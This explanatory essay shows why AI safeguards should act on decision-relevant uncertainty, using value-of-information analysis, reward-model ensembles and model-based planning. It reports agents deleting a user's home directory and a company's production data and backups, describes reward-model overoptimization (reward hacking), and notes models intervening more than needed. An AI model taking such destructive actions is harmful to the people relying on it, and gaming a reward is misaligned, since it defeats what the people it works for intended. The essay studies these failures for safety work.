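# Decision-Relevant and Decision-Irrelevant Uncertainty in AI Safeguards

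## Safeguards that act on uncertainty

Some proposed AI safeguards change what a system does when it is unsure. A language model can learn to avoid responses that several scoring models rate very differently, a robot can steer around terrain it cannot evaluate, and a software agent can stop and ask its user. These safeguards work only if the system is uncertain about the right things. Decision theory, the study of how to choose under uncertainty, offers a way to identify those things. Uncertainty is decision-relevant if resolving it could change which available action is best, and decision-irrelevant otherwise. How much a change of action affects harm depends on the loss function, a rule that scores how bad each action would be in each possible state of the world.

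Suppose an office assistant built on a language model is asked to write up the quarter's figures and free some space on a full disk. It assigns equal probability to the manager wanting the report as a PDF or a spreadsheet. It is 99.9% confident that a folder of old exports contains no backups, but the folder holds the firm's only backups. A safeguard that makes the assistant ask the manager whenever its confidence falls below 90% will prompt a question about the file format but allow it to delete the folder.

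The assistant's doubt about the format is decision-irrelevant if the manager would accept either one. If the manager prefers one, the doubt is decision-relevant, but a wrong guess can be fixed with a minute's conversion. Deleting the folder could be harmless or disastrous depending on its contents, but the assistant has almost no doubt about them, so a safeguard that acts on doubt has little to detect. The safeguard therefore fails in both cases, by prompting caution about the format and not about the folder. Raising the confidence threshold to 99.95% would make the assistant ask before deleting the folder, but it would also make it ask about nearly everything else.

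Agents have made mistakes much like the one with the folder. In August 2026 Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* relayed a developer's account that Anthropic's model, when asked for a backup, mistook the user's home directory for a backup it had put in the wrong place and deleted it. That April a coding agent at PocketOS, a small maker of car-rental software, tried to fix a credential problem in a test environment by deleting some cloud storage. The live database used the same storage, and the backups were deleted too, though the hosting company later restored the data. The agent wrote afterwards that it had "guessed instead of verifying", according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. A language model's later account of its actions is weak evidence of what it estimated beforehand, so the agent may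 have had a doubt and failed to act on it.

### Learning a reward from comparisons

Much of the work on these safeguards concerns the reward model, which learns from human judgments to score how good a response or action is. Developers need one because it is hard to write a formula for a good answer or a well-scrambled egg, while most people can tell which of two attempts is better. Christiano, Leike and colleagues made this approach work with deep neural networks in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). People watched pairs of short clips of simulated robots and Atari games and picked the better clip. About an hour of these comparisons was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

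To turn choices into scores, Christiano and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and is still the usual choice for language models. For a prompt $x$ and two responses $y_1$ and $y_2$ with rewards $r(x,y_1)$ and $r(x,y_2)$, it sets the probability that a person prefers the first at

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

The predicted chance that a person will choose one response over another depends only on the gap between their scores. Equal scores give each response a 50% chance, while the higher-scoring response has a 73% chance with a gap of one point and 95% with a gap of three. Elo ratings predict the results of chess games in much the same way. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that this is logistic regression on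 reward differences and that the raw score has no absolute meaning. Adding any constant to all the scores for a prompt leaves the predicted choices unchanged.

The judgments are fallible. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which caps the predicted probability that a person prefers one option at 95%, however large the difference in predicted reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that two reasonable annotators may also disagree, and that a labeler may reward a confident answer that is wrong. Random errors average out over many comparisons, but if labelers share a preference for confident answers, the reward model learns it as part of what people want.

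Comparisons are no longer the only source of reward. For mathematics and code, developers often use automatic checks, such as running the program against tests. For open-ended tasks, an AI judge can add up points from a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) trained small language models with a range of such judges and compared the judges' verdicts with those of stronger reference models. Very weak judges harmed training, but closer agreement with the reference models did not reliably improve it. On a set of medical tasks, one model scored 0.46 when trained with one judge and 0.37 with another that agreed more closely with the references. Plesner and colleagues did not trace which errors mattered, but their result suggests that a judge's overall error rate does not fully predict how much its errors harm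 training.

### How errors become targets

A reward model is only useful once a policy, the rule or trained model that chooses actions or responses, optimizes against it. The simplest method is best-of-n selection, which generates $n$ responses to a prompt and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. If each score is the true quality plus some error, the selected response tends to be good, overrated, or both. The overrating is usually mild with two candidates, but selecting from a thousand gives many more chances to pick a response that the reward model badly overrates.

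Reinforcement learning goes further and changes the policy itself, over many rounds of trial and scoring, so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the model they started with, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The KL divergence measures how far the new policy's probabilities have drifted from the old ones, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes that drift. The best policy under this objective multiplies the old probability of each response by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales, so a response's relative probability grows exponentially with the amount by which the reward model overrates it. If $\beta$ is 0.5 and the reward model overrates a response by two points, the error alone makes that response about 55 times more likely relative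 to one with an accurate score.

The KL penalty limits how far the policy can move to exploit an error in the reward model, but it doesn't correct the error. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) adds that the penalty also penalizes movement away from the starting point that brings real improvement. The paper also notes that the reward model learns from a fixed set of comparisons, while optimization pushes the policy toward responses unlike the ones in that set, where the reward model is more likely to make mistakes.

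The policy optimizes a proxy reward, which stands in for a true reward that nobody can compute. Overoptimization occurs when the proxy keeps rising while the true reward stalls or falls. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) reprints an example from Atari games, where the game's own score can serve as the true reward. The experimenters froze a fully trained reward model and trained a new agent against it from scratch. During training, the reward model's score for the agent rose while the actual game score collapsed.

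### Representing doubt about the reward

The agent in that experiment could not tell which of the reward model's scores had little data behind them. An ordinary reward model returns one number per response, with no indication of whether that number is based on ten thousand similar comparisons or none. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* that developers should replace this number with a distribution over rewards. The underlying idea is a belief distribution, which is a set of candidate reward functions, each with a probability. For example, there might be a 70% chance that the user mainly wants brevity and a 30% chance that they mainly want completeness. A short, thorough answer then scores well under both candidates, while a long one scores well under only one.

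Nobody can list every candidate reward function for language, so developers often train several models for the same task and combine their scores. This group of models is called an ensemble. The models may differ in their random starting values or in the sample of comparisons used to train them. Developers use the spread of the models' scores for one response as their measure of uncertainty.

An ensemble of reward models is a rough substitute for a belief distribution. Hahami and colleagues calculate that with five members the estimated variance is typically off by about 71%. By the same formula, reducing the error to 10% would take about 200 members, and ensembles usually have between three and ten. Two members can also appear to disagree while predicting identical choices, because Bradley-Terry scores are free to shift by a constant for each prompt. Eisenstein and colleagues addressed this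 by adding a small training penalty that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair toward zero. A deeper limit is that all members usually come from one training recipe, so the ensemble gives no weight to a reward function that the recipe never produces.

Researchers commonly divide uncertainty by its source. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data and shrinks as data arrives, while aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the process that produces the data and isn't reduced by collecting more. Both can lead to the same prediction. A reward model may give even odds between two poems because a thousand readers split evenly, or between two medical answers because its training data included nothing like them. The members of a good ensemble would all predict 50% for the poems but differ widely on the medical answers. *RewardUQ* (2026) criticizes standard reward models for leaving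 out epistemic uncertainty, and *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) builds a model with a separate random component for each type.

The distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty helps in deciding whether to collect more data, but it classifies uncertainty by its source, not by whether it affects the decision. The office assistant's doubt about the file format is epistemic, since one question would settle it, but it is still trivial. The labelers' preference for confident answers fits neither category well, because more labels of the same kind would only make the reward model more confident in its error. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2025) argues that the two terms have come to cover too many distinct quantities, and proposes deriving the measure of uncertainty from the decision and its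 loss function.

### Penalties, cautious plans and questions

The 2018 research agenda by Leike and colleagues, most of whom worked at DeepMind, is a clear early statement of the hope that uncertainty could make agents safer. They expected two benefits from a reward model that could estimate its own uncertainty. During training, the estimates could help direct human feedback to the most informative situations. An agent could also defer to a person, or fall back on risk-averse choices, "when uncertainty is large", for instance on inputs unlike its training data. This trigger depends on the size of the uncertainty, regardless of what the uncertainty is about. They called ensembles a very strong baseline for estimating uncertainty, but warned that existing estimates were not good enough to handle unfamiliar inputs reliably.

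Penalizing ensemble disagreement builds caution into the reward. Say five reward models give one response the scores 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.2 and −1.2, and give another 1.1, 1.2, 1.0, 1.3 and 0.9. The first has the higher average, 1.4 against 1.1. Subtracting half the variance reverses the order, to about 0.34 against 1.09, and so does taking each response's lowest score. Hahami and colleagues derive all of these rules from one formula, $-\beta \log \mathbb{E}[e^{-r/\beta}]$, in which an imagined adversary shifts the belief distribution toward low rewards and incurs a penalty scaled by $\beta$. A very large $\beta$ gives the plain average, a $\beta$ near zero gives the minimum, and for a normal distribution the result is the average minus the variance divided by $2\beta$. None of these rules helps with shared error, the part that all the models have in common. If all five models overrate a response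 by two points, that error adds nothing to their disagreement, and Eisenstein and colleagues found real cases of this.

Conservative planning applies the same caution to whole courses of action. A planner predicts where each option would lead, then ranks the options by their worst plausible value, or by their expected value minus a penalty for uncertainty. The uncertainty can be about the reward. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017), for example, treats the reward a designer wrote down only as evidence of what the designer wanted. The uncertainty can also be about facts, such as whether the folder holds backups. An assistant that gave this a 5% chance, and counted that as plausible, would move the folder to an archive and delete nothing. At 0.1%, its choice would depend on where it drew the line between plausible and negligible.

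With deferral, the system leaves the decision to a human instead of acting on its own estimate. Researchers have used a small mathematical model, the off-switch game, to study when a machine has reason to defer. In practice, the difficulty is knowing when to interrupt someone. *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (2026), an overview of agents that operate computers and robots, argues that this depends on the consequences, since a degree of uncertainty that is acceptable before a reversible action may be unacceptable before an irreversible one. Asking whenever confidence drops prevents some failures but defeats the point of having an agent. In at least one test, current language models do intervene too often. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (2026) pairs problems that need clarification or repair before action with matched problems in which the uncertainty can stand. The models could recognize the cases that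 needed intervention, but they also intervened when they already had enough information to act. Telling them explicitly what a response had to contain helped considerably, though the amount varied by model.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues wrote in 2017 that being uncertain about the true reward is "only half the battle". They said a robot also needs the "right" kind of uncertainty, so that it knows what it knows and what it doesn't. For the office assistant, that would mean being uncertain about the folder.

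## Measuring which uncertainty a decision depends on

Decision analysts can measure how much an uncertainty matters to a decision. Their measure, the value of information, is how much better they expect the decision to turn out if the decision maker resolves the uncertainty before choosing.

### What an answer is worth

Suppose the office assistant can run a cleanup script that deletes the folder of old exports. Running the script gains 10 points if nobody needs the folder and loses 1,000 if the folder holds needed backups. The assistant puts the probability of needed backups at 0.005. Skipping the script gains 0. The assistant must also choose the report's format. It has a 50% chance of guessing the format the manager wants, and a right guess is worth 0.2 points whether or not the script runs.

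Running the script has an expected value of 0.995 × 10 − 0.005 × 1,000, or 4.95, so without more information the assistant should run it. If it could look inside the folder first, it would run the script only if the folder was harmless, for an expected value of 9.95. Looking is therefore worth 5. The expected value is 0.1 if the assistant guesses the format and 0.2 if it knows it, so asking is worth 0.1.

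| | Report format | Folder contents |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 1 bit | 0.045 bits |
| Chance that the answer changes the action | 50% | 0.5% |
| Gain if it does | 0.2 | 1,000 |
| Value of perfect information | 0.1 | 5 |

Entropy, the standard measure of unpredictability, ranks the format far above the folder. So does the probability that an answer would change the action, which *Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support* (Straub, Betz and colleagues, 2025) discusses as an alternative to the value of information. Neither measure accounts for how much better the new action would be. Even if the assistant were 99.9% confident that the folder was harmless, as in the opening example, looking would still be worth 1 point, ten times as much as asking about the format.

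In general, let $u(a,\theta)$ be the utility of action $a$ when the true state of the world is $\theta$. The value of perfect information is

$$\mathrm{VPI} = \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[\max_a u(a,\theta)\big] - \max_a \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[u(a,\theta)\big]$$

In the first term, the decision maker learns $\theta$ and then picks the best action for it. In the second, they must pick one action for all possible states. *Value of Information* (2017), which applies the idea to health policy, credits the concept to Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer's 1961 work. In 1966, the decision analyst Ronald Howard defined it as the most a decision maker would pay to learn the answer before acting. *A Graph-Theoretic Analysis of Information Value* (2013) notes that this price generally differs from the gain in expected utility. The two are equal if every unit of money is worth the same to the decision maker,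 as every point is here.

Looking inside the folder settles one unknown and leaves the format open, so strictly speaking the 5 points are the value of partial perfect information. For an unknown $X$ that makes up only part of $\theta$, the formula becomes

$$V(X) = \mathbb{E}_X\Big[\max_a \mathbb{E}\big[u(a,\theta) \mid X\big]\Big] - \max_a \mathbb{E}\big[u(a,\theta)\big]$$

Most real information is imperfect as well as partial. Suppose a quick scan raises an alarm for 80% of folders with backups and 5% of folders without. After an alarm, the probability of backups is about 7%, and the assistant should skip the script. Putting the scan's result in place of $X$ in the same formula gives the scan a value of 3.5 points. Its value could never exceed the 5 points for looking.

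Getting information usually takes time, attention or other resources, and the last step is to subtract their value from the value of the information. If a question takes half a point's worth of the manager's attention, the assistant should ask about the folder and guess the format, which is the reverse of what the 90% confidence rule produced. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) have language-model agents estimate this difference before each question they might ask.

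### Why free information should not hurt

The philosopher A. J. Ayer asked why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence if one based on less is equally correct relative to its own evidence. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good answered by proving that free information never lowers the expected utility of an ideal decision maker. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, points to earlier versions of Good's answer in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson.

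The proof is short. An observation has possible results $e_1, e_2, \dots$, and $g(k,a)$ is the probability of result $e_k$ times the expected utility of action $a$ given that result. Someone who observes and then chooses can expect the left side below, while someone who chooses without observing can expect the right:

$$\sum_k \max_a g(k,a) \;\ge\; \max_a \sum_k g(k,a)$$

The left side cannot be smaller, because an observer can pick the same action whatever the result. The two sides are equal exactly when some single action is best after every possible result. *Revelation Control* (2026) states this criterion for any finite set of actions and adds that an observation can therefore be predictive and still have no value for the decision.

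Suppose, for example, that a worse scan of the folder raises an alarm for 80% of folders with backups but also for 60% of those without. An alarm then raises the probability of backups from 0.5% to 0.67%, and the absence of an alarm lowers it to 0.25%. The script is worth running if the probability is below about 0.99%, so the assistant should run it in either case. The scan makes the assistant's estimate more accurate but has no value because it can't change the decision.

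Schwarz calls the general conclusion "clearly false" in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*. It rests on several assumptions, which Skyrms spells out in *The Value of Knowledge*. Making the observation must not affect the outcome. Skyrms gives the example of checking that a match is dry by lighting it, which uses up the match. The decision maker must also expect to update its beliefs properly and then choose the best action.

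The theorem also fails under evidential decision theory, which rates an act partly by what choosing it would reveal about the world. Skyrms illustrates this with a version of Newcomb's problem, in which a good predictor has put $1,000,000 in a closed box only if it expects the chooser to take that box alone and leave a visible $1,000. An evidential decision maker would turn down a free look inside the closed box, because after looking it would take both boxes whatever it saw, and taking both is evidence that the closed box is empty.

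For AI safeguards, the assumption most likely to fail is that the system will choose the best action. For example, a system might follow a fixed rule of running the script whenever the chance of backups is below 10%, even though running stops being worthwhile at 0.99%. For a folder with a 12% chance, the system skips the script and the firm loses nothing. A free and accurate check might then be equally likely to move the chance to 5% or to 19%. At 19% the system still does nothing, but at 5% it runs the script, with an expected loss of 40.5 points. The check therefore lowers the expected result from 0 to about −20.

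For a rule that depends only on current beliefs, more information never hurts if and only if the rule's expected loss is a concave function of those beliefs (Iqbal and Rainforth, 2026, *Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers*). Concave means that mixing two beliefs never gives a lower expected loss than averaging their separate losses with the same weights. Always choosing the best action meets this condition, but the 10% threshold does not, because its expected loss climbs to 91 points just below 10% and drops to zero above it.

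### Uncertainty as expected loss

*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* builds its definition of uncertainty from the same materials. Given beliefs $p$ about an unknown $z$, and a loss $\ell(a,z)$ for each action, uncertainty is the loss that the decision maker expects from the best action:

$$h[p] = \min_a \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p}\big[\ell(a,z)\big]$$

Statisticians developed this idea before machine learning researchers took an interest in it. According to *One if by Land, Two if by Sea* (2026), Morris DeGroot generalized Shannon's entropy to arbitrary loss functions, following work by David Blackwell and Dennis Lindley on comparing experiments. If the loss is regret, meaning how much worse an action is than the best action for the true state, then $h$ equals the value of perfect information. With this loss, the assistant's uncertainty is 5 for the folder and 0.1 for the format.

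Familiar measures of uncertainty, such as variance and entropy, correspond to the expected loss in particular decisions. If the action is to state a number and the loss is the squared error, the best number is the mean and the expected loss is the variance. If the action is to report a probability for each outcome and the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability reported for the outcome that occurs, the best report is one's actual beliefs and the expected loss is their entropy. Entropy ranks uncertainty about the format above uncertainty about the folder because it measures the expected loss in a forecasting task. A forecaster can say 99.5% and rarely suffer a large penalty, but the assistant has to decide whether to delete the folder.

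Straub and colleagues make a similar point about the Sobol' index, a popular engineering measure of the share of a model's variance due to one input. The index matches the relative value of information when utility falls with the square of the error, as when a builder wants capacity to match demand and considers too much as bad as too little. It may be a poor guide when a shortfall is much worse than an excess.

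*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* also uses the new definition to replace the split between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty with one between reducible and irreducible uncertainty. The irreducible part is the uncertainty expected to remain after unlimited new data, and the reducible part is the rest of the current uncertainty. The size of each depends on the loss function, how the system learns and how it collects data. For example, an assistant that can open files can remove all its doubt about the folder, while one that can only read file names may never do so, however many it reads. Since no system has unlimited data, the paper recommends estimating how much a realistic amount of new data would reduce uncertainty.

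Uncertainty that nobody can remove may still matter to a decision. In an example from Straub and colleagues, an engineer chooses among three protective structures without knowing the largest load the structure will face. Knowing the load in advance would be worth €1.88 million, about twice the value of resolving all the uncertainty that research could resolve. But the load is random, so no study can reveal it in advance. The engineer can respond only by choosing a structure, and an assistant with an unanswerable question can likewise respond only by choosing how to act.

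Developers often use a score called BALD (Bayesian active learning by disagreement) to choose which data to label, and many researchers read it as the epistemic part of uncertainty. For a model with uncertain parameters $w$,

$$\mathrm{BALD} = H[p(z)] - \mathbb{E}_w\big[H[p(z \mid w)]\big]$$

where $H$ is entropy. The score is high when different versions of the model make confident but conflicting predictions. If one version gives a medical answer a 95% chance of being right and another gives it 5%, their average is 50%, which has 1 bit of entropy. Each version alone has only 0.29 bits, so BALD is 0.71 bits. Two versions that both predict 50% score zero.

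*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* shows that BALD is only an estimate of how far the entropy of a model's predictions would eventually fall as it gets more data. The estimate can be badly wrong when data are scarce, because the model is then bad at simulating its future data. BALD still beat plain predictive entropy in active-learning experiments, in which a model chooses its own training data, even though it tended to estimate the long-run fall less accurately. The paper suggests that BALD better tracks how much the next observation will reveal about the model's parameters.

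A more basic limitation of BALD for a safeguard is that its formula includes neither actions nor stakes. If the assistant could settle either doubt with one question, BALD would score the question about the format at 1 bit and the one about the folder at 0.045 bits.

### Doubts that no decision turns on

The simplest kind of irrelevant uncertainty is about an amount that every option shares. Tomorrow the firm may win or lose a contract worth 100,000 points, regardless of what the assistant does with the folder. The contract adds the same amount to both terms of the formula, so it cancels out, even though it accounts for most of the variance in the firm's total. Constants that can shift all of a reward model's scores for a prompt cancel in the same way.

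Uncertainty about the reward is also irrelevant if every candidate reward function ranks the same option first. For instance, doubling all the utilities doesn't change any choice. Torsell notes that the standard axioms of rational choice determine a person's utilities only up to a positive rescaling and an added constant.

Even when the reward functions all rank the outcomes the same way, though, uncertainty between them can matter to the decision. The same option must be best under all of them once its risks are included. Suppose the assistant thinks that losing the backups would mean a loss of either 1,000 or 3,000 points, with equal probability. On both figures, clearing the disk is better than doing nothing, and doing nothing is better than losing the backups. But running the script has an expected gain of 4.95 points at the lower figure and an expected loss of 5.05 at the higher one,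 so learning which figure is right is worth about 2.5 points.

Many other irrelevant doubts concern options that the decision maker would reject anyway. The three structures in the example from Straub and colleagues cost €13 million, €15 million and €17 million to build. Adding expected damage brings the totals to €18.31 million, €15.84 million and €17.12 million, so the middle structure is best. Resolving uncertainty about the strength of the most expensive structure is worth nothing, because even if it were indestructible, its building cost alone would exceed the middle structure's total.

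Uncertainty about a rejected option still matters if a finding could make that option the best choice. The cheapest structure is also a worse choice than the middle one, but learning its strength is worth €459,000, more than any other single research finding. It would become the best choice if it proved strong enough to bring its expected damage below €2.84 million, and there is a 36% chance that learning its strength would change the decision.

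Checking unknowns one at a time can also misleadingly give each a value of zero. Suppose the script does damage only if the folder holds backups and the firm's other copy has failed, each with an independent probability of 0.5%. Learning either fact alone is worth nothing, because it would raise the risk to at most 0.5%, still low enough to run the script. Learning both is worth 0.025 points, because the assistant would then skip the script in the one case where it does damage. Straub and colleagues note that the value of a group of unknowns can be more or less than the sum of their separate values.

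### When the decision and the harm come apart

The value of information depends on the utilities used to calculate it. Suppose the script's developer counted only disk space, so that running the script gains 10 points whether or not the folder holds backups. The assistant's uncertainty about the backups is then irrelevant to its decision, and resolving it has a value of zero, even though the firm would still lose 1,000 points if backups were deleted. Making the assistant less sure would not prevent that loss, and neither would having it look inside the folder, because it would delete any backups it found.

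Harm can also increase when the utilities are nearly right. An ideal assistant would leave alone a folder with a 50% chance of holding backups. Looking inside is worth 5 points, the same as for the folder with a 0.5% chance, but all of the gain comes from clearing harmless folders. Suppose the assistant instead uses a free scan that catches 99.5% of backups and raises no false alarms. When the scan finds nothing, the chance of backups falls to about 0.5% and the assistant runs the script.

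This scan is worth a net 2.5 points to the assistant, but it raises the expected loss from destroyed backups from 0 to 2.5. The extra disk space justifies that risk if losing the backups is accurately valued at 1,000 points, but the free scan leaves the firm worse off if the true loss is above 2,000. Good's theorem guarantees only that expected utility will not fall by the agent's own calculation.

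An agent may also stop investigating before other people have the information they need. Iqbal and Rainforth simulated a manufacturer who tests parts of a batch before a sceptical consumer decides whether to accept it. The consumer suspected four of the batch's sixteen zones and had to be at least 80% sure that the batch was good. One testing policy served the manufacturer's own decision and stopped once that decision was clear. On 73% of batches, it stopped before the fifteenth of 30 possible inspections, and the consumer accepted fewer than 1% of them. The policy's average loss was 0.65, compared with 0.52 from testing zones at random.

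When Iqbal and Rainforth trained a policy for the consumer's decision, the loss fell to 0.27. That policy tested for longer and made 96% of its first five inspections in the suspect zones, compared with 15% for the other policy. An AI agent that gathers evidence for a supervisor could make the same mistake as the first manufacturer if it is rewarded in training only for reducing its own uncertainty.

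The value of looking inside the folder also depends on the available actions. Suppose the assistant can move the folder to an archive, for a gain of 9 points whatever it contains. Archiving then beats deleting, and the value of looking falls from 5 points to about 1. If archiving gains the full 10 points, looking has no value. Looking also has no value if the assistant has to run the script whatever it finds. The value of information is zero in both cases, but the backups are safe only in the first. In the second, the expected loss from losing them is still 5 points.

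Although a new option can thus make information less valuable, adding a separate decision never lowers its value. *Adding Decision Problem Makes Information More Valuable* (2026) shows that every possible piece of information is at least as valuable in one decision problem as in another exactly when the first problem is equivalent to the second plus a separate decision with its own payoff. Looking inside the folder might become more valuable, for example, if the firm also had to decide whether to renew its backup service.

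The measure depends on the assistant's beliefs as much as on its utilities. At low probabilities, the value of looking inside the folder is 1,000 times the assistant's probability that it holds backups. If that probability is one in a million, looking is worth a thousandth of a point. If it is zero, looking is worth nothing, however large the possible loss. Later evidence can't raise a probability of zero, because Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability by the strength of the evidence. The same is true of a possibility that the system does not represent, such as a second program that depends on the same storage.

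Ordinary overconfidence has a similar effect. If 0.5% of such folders hold backups but the assistant puts the chance at 0.01%, it will value a check at 0.1 points when it is really worth 5, and will refuse one that carries a half-point penalty. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* stresses that the best action under a set of beliefs can be a poor one if the beliefs are wrong, and therefore calls for testing models against outside evidence before trusting them.

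Some developers train a model to report uncertainty by predicting a distribution over probabilities, which should be wide when the model has little data. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022) show that common training losses reward false certainty. Suppose a coin has landed heads in three of four flips. The loss is lowest if the model puts all its weight on a 75% chance of heads, just as it would be after 3,000 heads in 4,000 flips. Spreading the weight over several probabilities gives a higher loss, on average, than putting it all on their mean.

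Adding a prior that favors doubt prevents this collapse, but the reported uncertainty then depends partly on the prior. We can't determine from the data how strong the prior should be, because the data contain only the results of the coin flips and no correct level of uncertainty to compare with the model's. Without the prior, an agent using this model to calculate the value of information would see no reason to flip the coin a fifth time.

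## Why a more accurate model can lead to worse decisions

To calculate the value of an action, such as looking inside a folder, an agent needs a model that predicts what the action will do. Developers usually score these models by average accuracy, but a decision may depend on a few predictions that hardly affect the average. A model with higher average accuracy therefore doesn't always lead to better decisions.

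Researchers have studied this problem closely in model-based reinforcement learning. A robot or game-playing program records what happens after each action, and a model learns from these records to predict the next state from the current state and action. The system then plans by testing sequences of actions in the model. This usually takes less real-world trial and error than learning directly from rewards.

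### Predicting and choosing

Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020), in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, pointed out that such a system solves two separate optimization problems:

$$\text{Training:}\;\; \max_{\theta}\, \sum_{n=1}^{N} \log p_\theta(s_n' \mid s_n, a_n) \qquad \text{Control:}\;\; \max_{a_0, \dots, a_{T-1}} \mathbb{E}_{p_\theta}\Big[\sum_{k=0}^{T-1} r(s_k, a_k)\Big]$$

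The model is trained to make the recorded transitions, each from a state and action to the next state, as probable as possible. The controller then uses the model to choose the actions with the highest expected reward over a set number of future steps. Because the training objective doesn't include reward, a transition in which the robot might fall over counts no more than one in which nothing is at stake. Lambert and colleagues called this difference between the objectives in training and in use "objective mismatch".

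They looked for the mismatch in two standard simulations, one in which a cart has to balance a pole and one in which a two-legged "half-cheetah" has to run. For 1,000 cartpole models and 2,400 half-cheetah models, they compared the likelihood each model gave to test data with the average reward from ten trials of planning with it. Higher likelihood tended to go with higher reward when the test data came from expert runs, but they found no clear trend when the data covered the full range of states.

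Lambert and colleagues then deliberately degraded a cartpole model that earned a reward of 176, close to expert performance. They searched for changes to its last layer, about 1% of its parameters, that would lower the reward without lowering the likelihood. The reward fell to 98, while the likelihood rose slightly. The two models' plans looked similar except around one moment, when a small difference in prediction changed the outcome. The experiment shows that a likelihood score can't rule out bad models, but it doesn't show how often they arise in ordinary training, which doesn't search for them.

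A known theorem does link accuracy to performance, but the guarantee is loose. Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give it in this form:

$$|J_{\hat M}(\pi) - J_M(\pi)| \le \frac{\sqrt{2}\,\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\left(\sqrt{\epsilon_{\hat M}} + 2\sqrt{\epsilon_\pi}\right)$$

The left side is the gap between the total reward the model predicts for policy $\pi$ and the total the policy actually earns. On the right, $\epsilon_{\hat M}$ is the model's average error on the states in its data, $\epsilon_\pi$ measures how far the policy has moved from the one that collected the data, $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward for one step, and $\gamma$ is the weight of each step's reward relative to the step before. If $\gamma$ is 0.99 and $R_{\max}$ is 1, no policy can earn more than 100 in total, but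 keeping the contribution from $\epsilon_{\hat M}$ below 10 still requires an average error below about 0.0000005. The purpose of planning is to change the policy, which increases the contribution from $\epsilon_\pi$.

Wang (2026) found the same mismatch in *Learning from World Feedback*, after training four kinds of model for a simulated robot crossing a room of moving obstacles with only a partial view of it. The most accurate model had half the prediction error of the least accurate, yet planning with either gave similar rewards and collision rates (12% and 14%). A three-member ensemble also predicted better than the least accurate model, but planning with it led to collisions in 38% of runs. Wang counted average rewards as equivalent if they differed by less than about a quarter of the usual range, so modest differences in reward may remain. Wang limits the finding to settings with hidden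 information and abrupt penalties, and notes that more accurate models do tend to produce better plans in smooth, fully observable tasks.

*How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026) argues that rating a robot's world model by the quality of its generated images or video creates the same mismatch. *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility* (2026) makes a similar argument about the simulated people that robots train with. Researchers mostly judge these simulated people by how closely they resemble real people rather than by what the robots learn from them.

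### Bringing the decision into training

Lambert and colleagues tried to reduce the mismatch by giving full weight in training to transitions on the best path through the task and exponentially less weight to those farther away. This improved performance in cartpole when data were scarce. When they trained only on points very close to the best path, performance declined because the model failed on small departures from it. The larger problem is that the method requires knowing the best path in advance, and the model is built to find that path.

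Wei and colleagues reviewed 46 papers on remedies and sorted them into four families. One family, *distribution correction*, also reweights the data, often toward the states that the current policy visits. Developers can estimate those states without knowing the best path, and they update the weights as the policy changes. One such method, Transition Occupancy Matching, learned faster on simulated robots than a standard method that weighted all the data equally when training its model.

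*Control as inference* derives the training of both the model and the policy from one probabilistic problem. In *Mismatched No More*, Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021) trained a classifier to tell real transitions from imagined ones. The policy gets less reward for transitions that look fake, and the model gets more for transitions that look real and lead to high reward. With an ideal classifier, their shared objective is a lower bound on the logarithm of the real return. But the resulting model is deliberately optimistic. Wei and colleagues note that it tends to make goals appear closer than they are, which helps an agent explore. Using the same model to estimate a plan's risk would give a biased answer unless the estimate also included the correction for unrealistic transitions.

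*Differentiable planning* runs the planner during training and adjusts the model according to the results of the resulting plans. Wei and colleagues call this the most direct solution but note that it adds complexity and approximations. In one experiment, it beat likelihood training when the model was small or the data included distracting variables.

### Being right about value

The most common remedy in the survey is *value equivalence*, which lets a model be wrong about anything that does not change the value of a plan. The value $V(s)$ of a state is the total future reward that an agent expects from that state. To value an action, a planner adds its immediate reward to the discounted average value of the states that might follow. The model's forecast of the next state affects the action's value only through that average.

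Suppose the office assistant has two models of its cleanup script, and running the script has a 5% chance of destroying needed backups. The first model predicts every file name and timestamp correctly but puts that chance at 0.5%. The second gets the chance right but can't predict the timestamps. The error about the backups lowers the first model's log-likelihood by only about 0.1 bits on average, while the second model loses a full bit for every yes-or-no detail it leaves to chance. The first model is therefore much better by likelihood. But an assistant using it expects to gain 4.95 points by running the script, so it runs the script, for a true expected loss of 40.5 points. The second model predicts that loss correctly, so an assistant using it leaves the folder alone.

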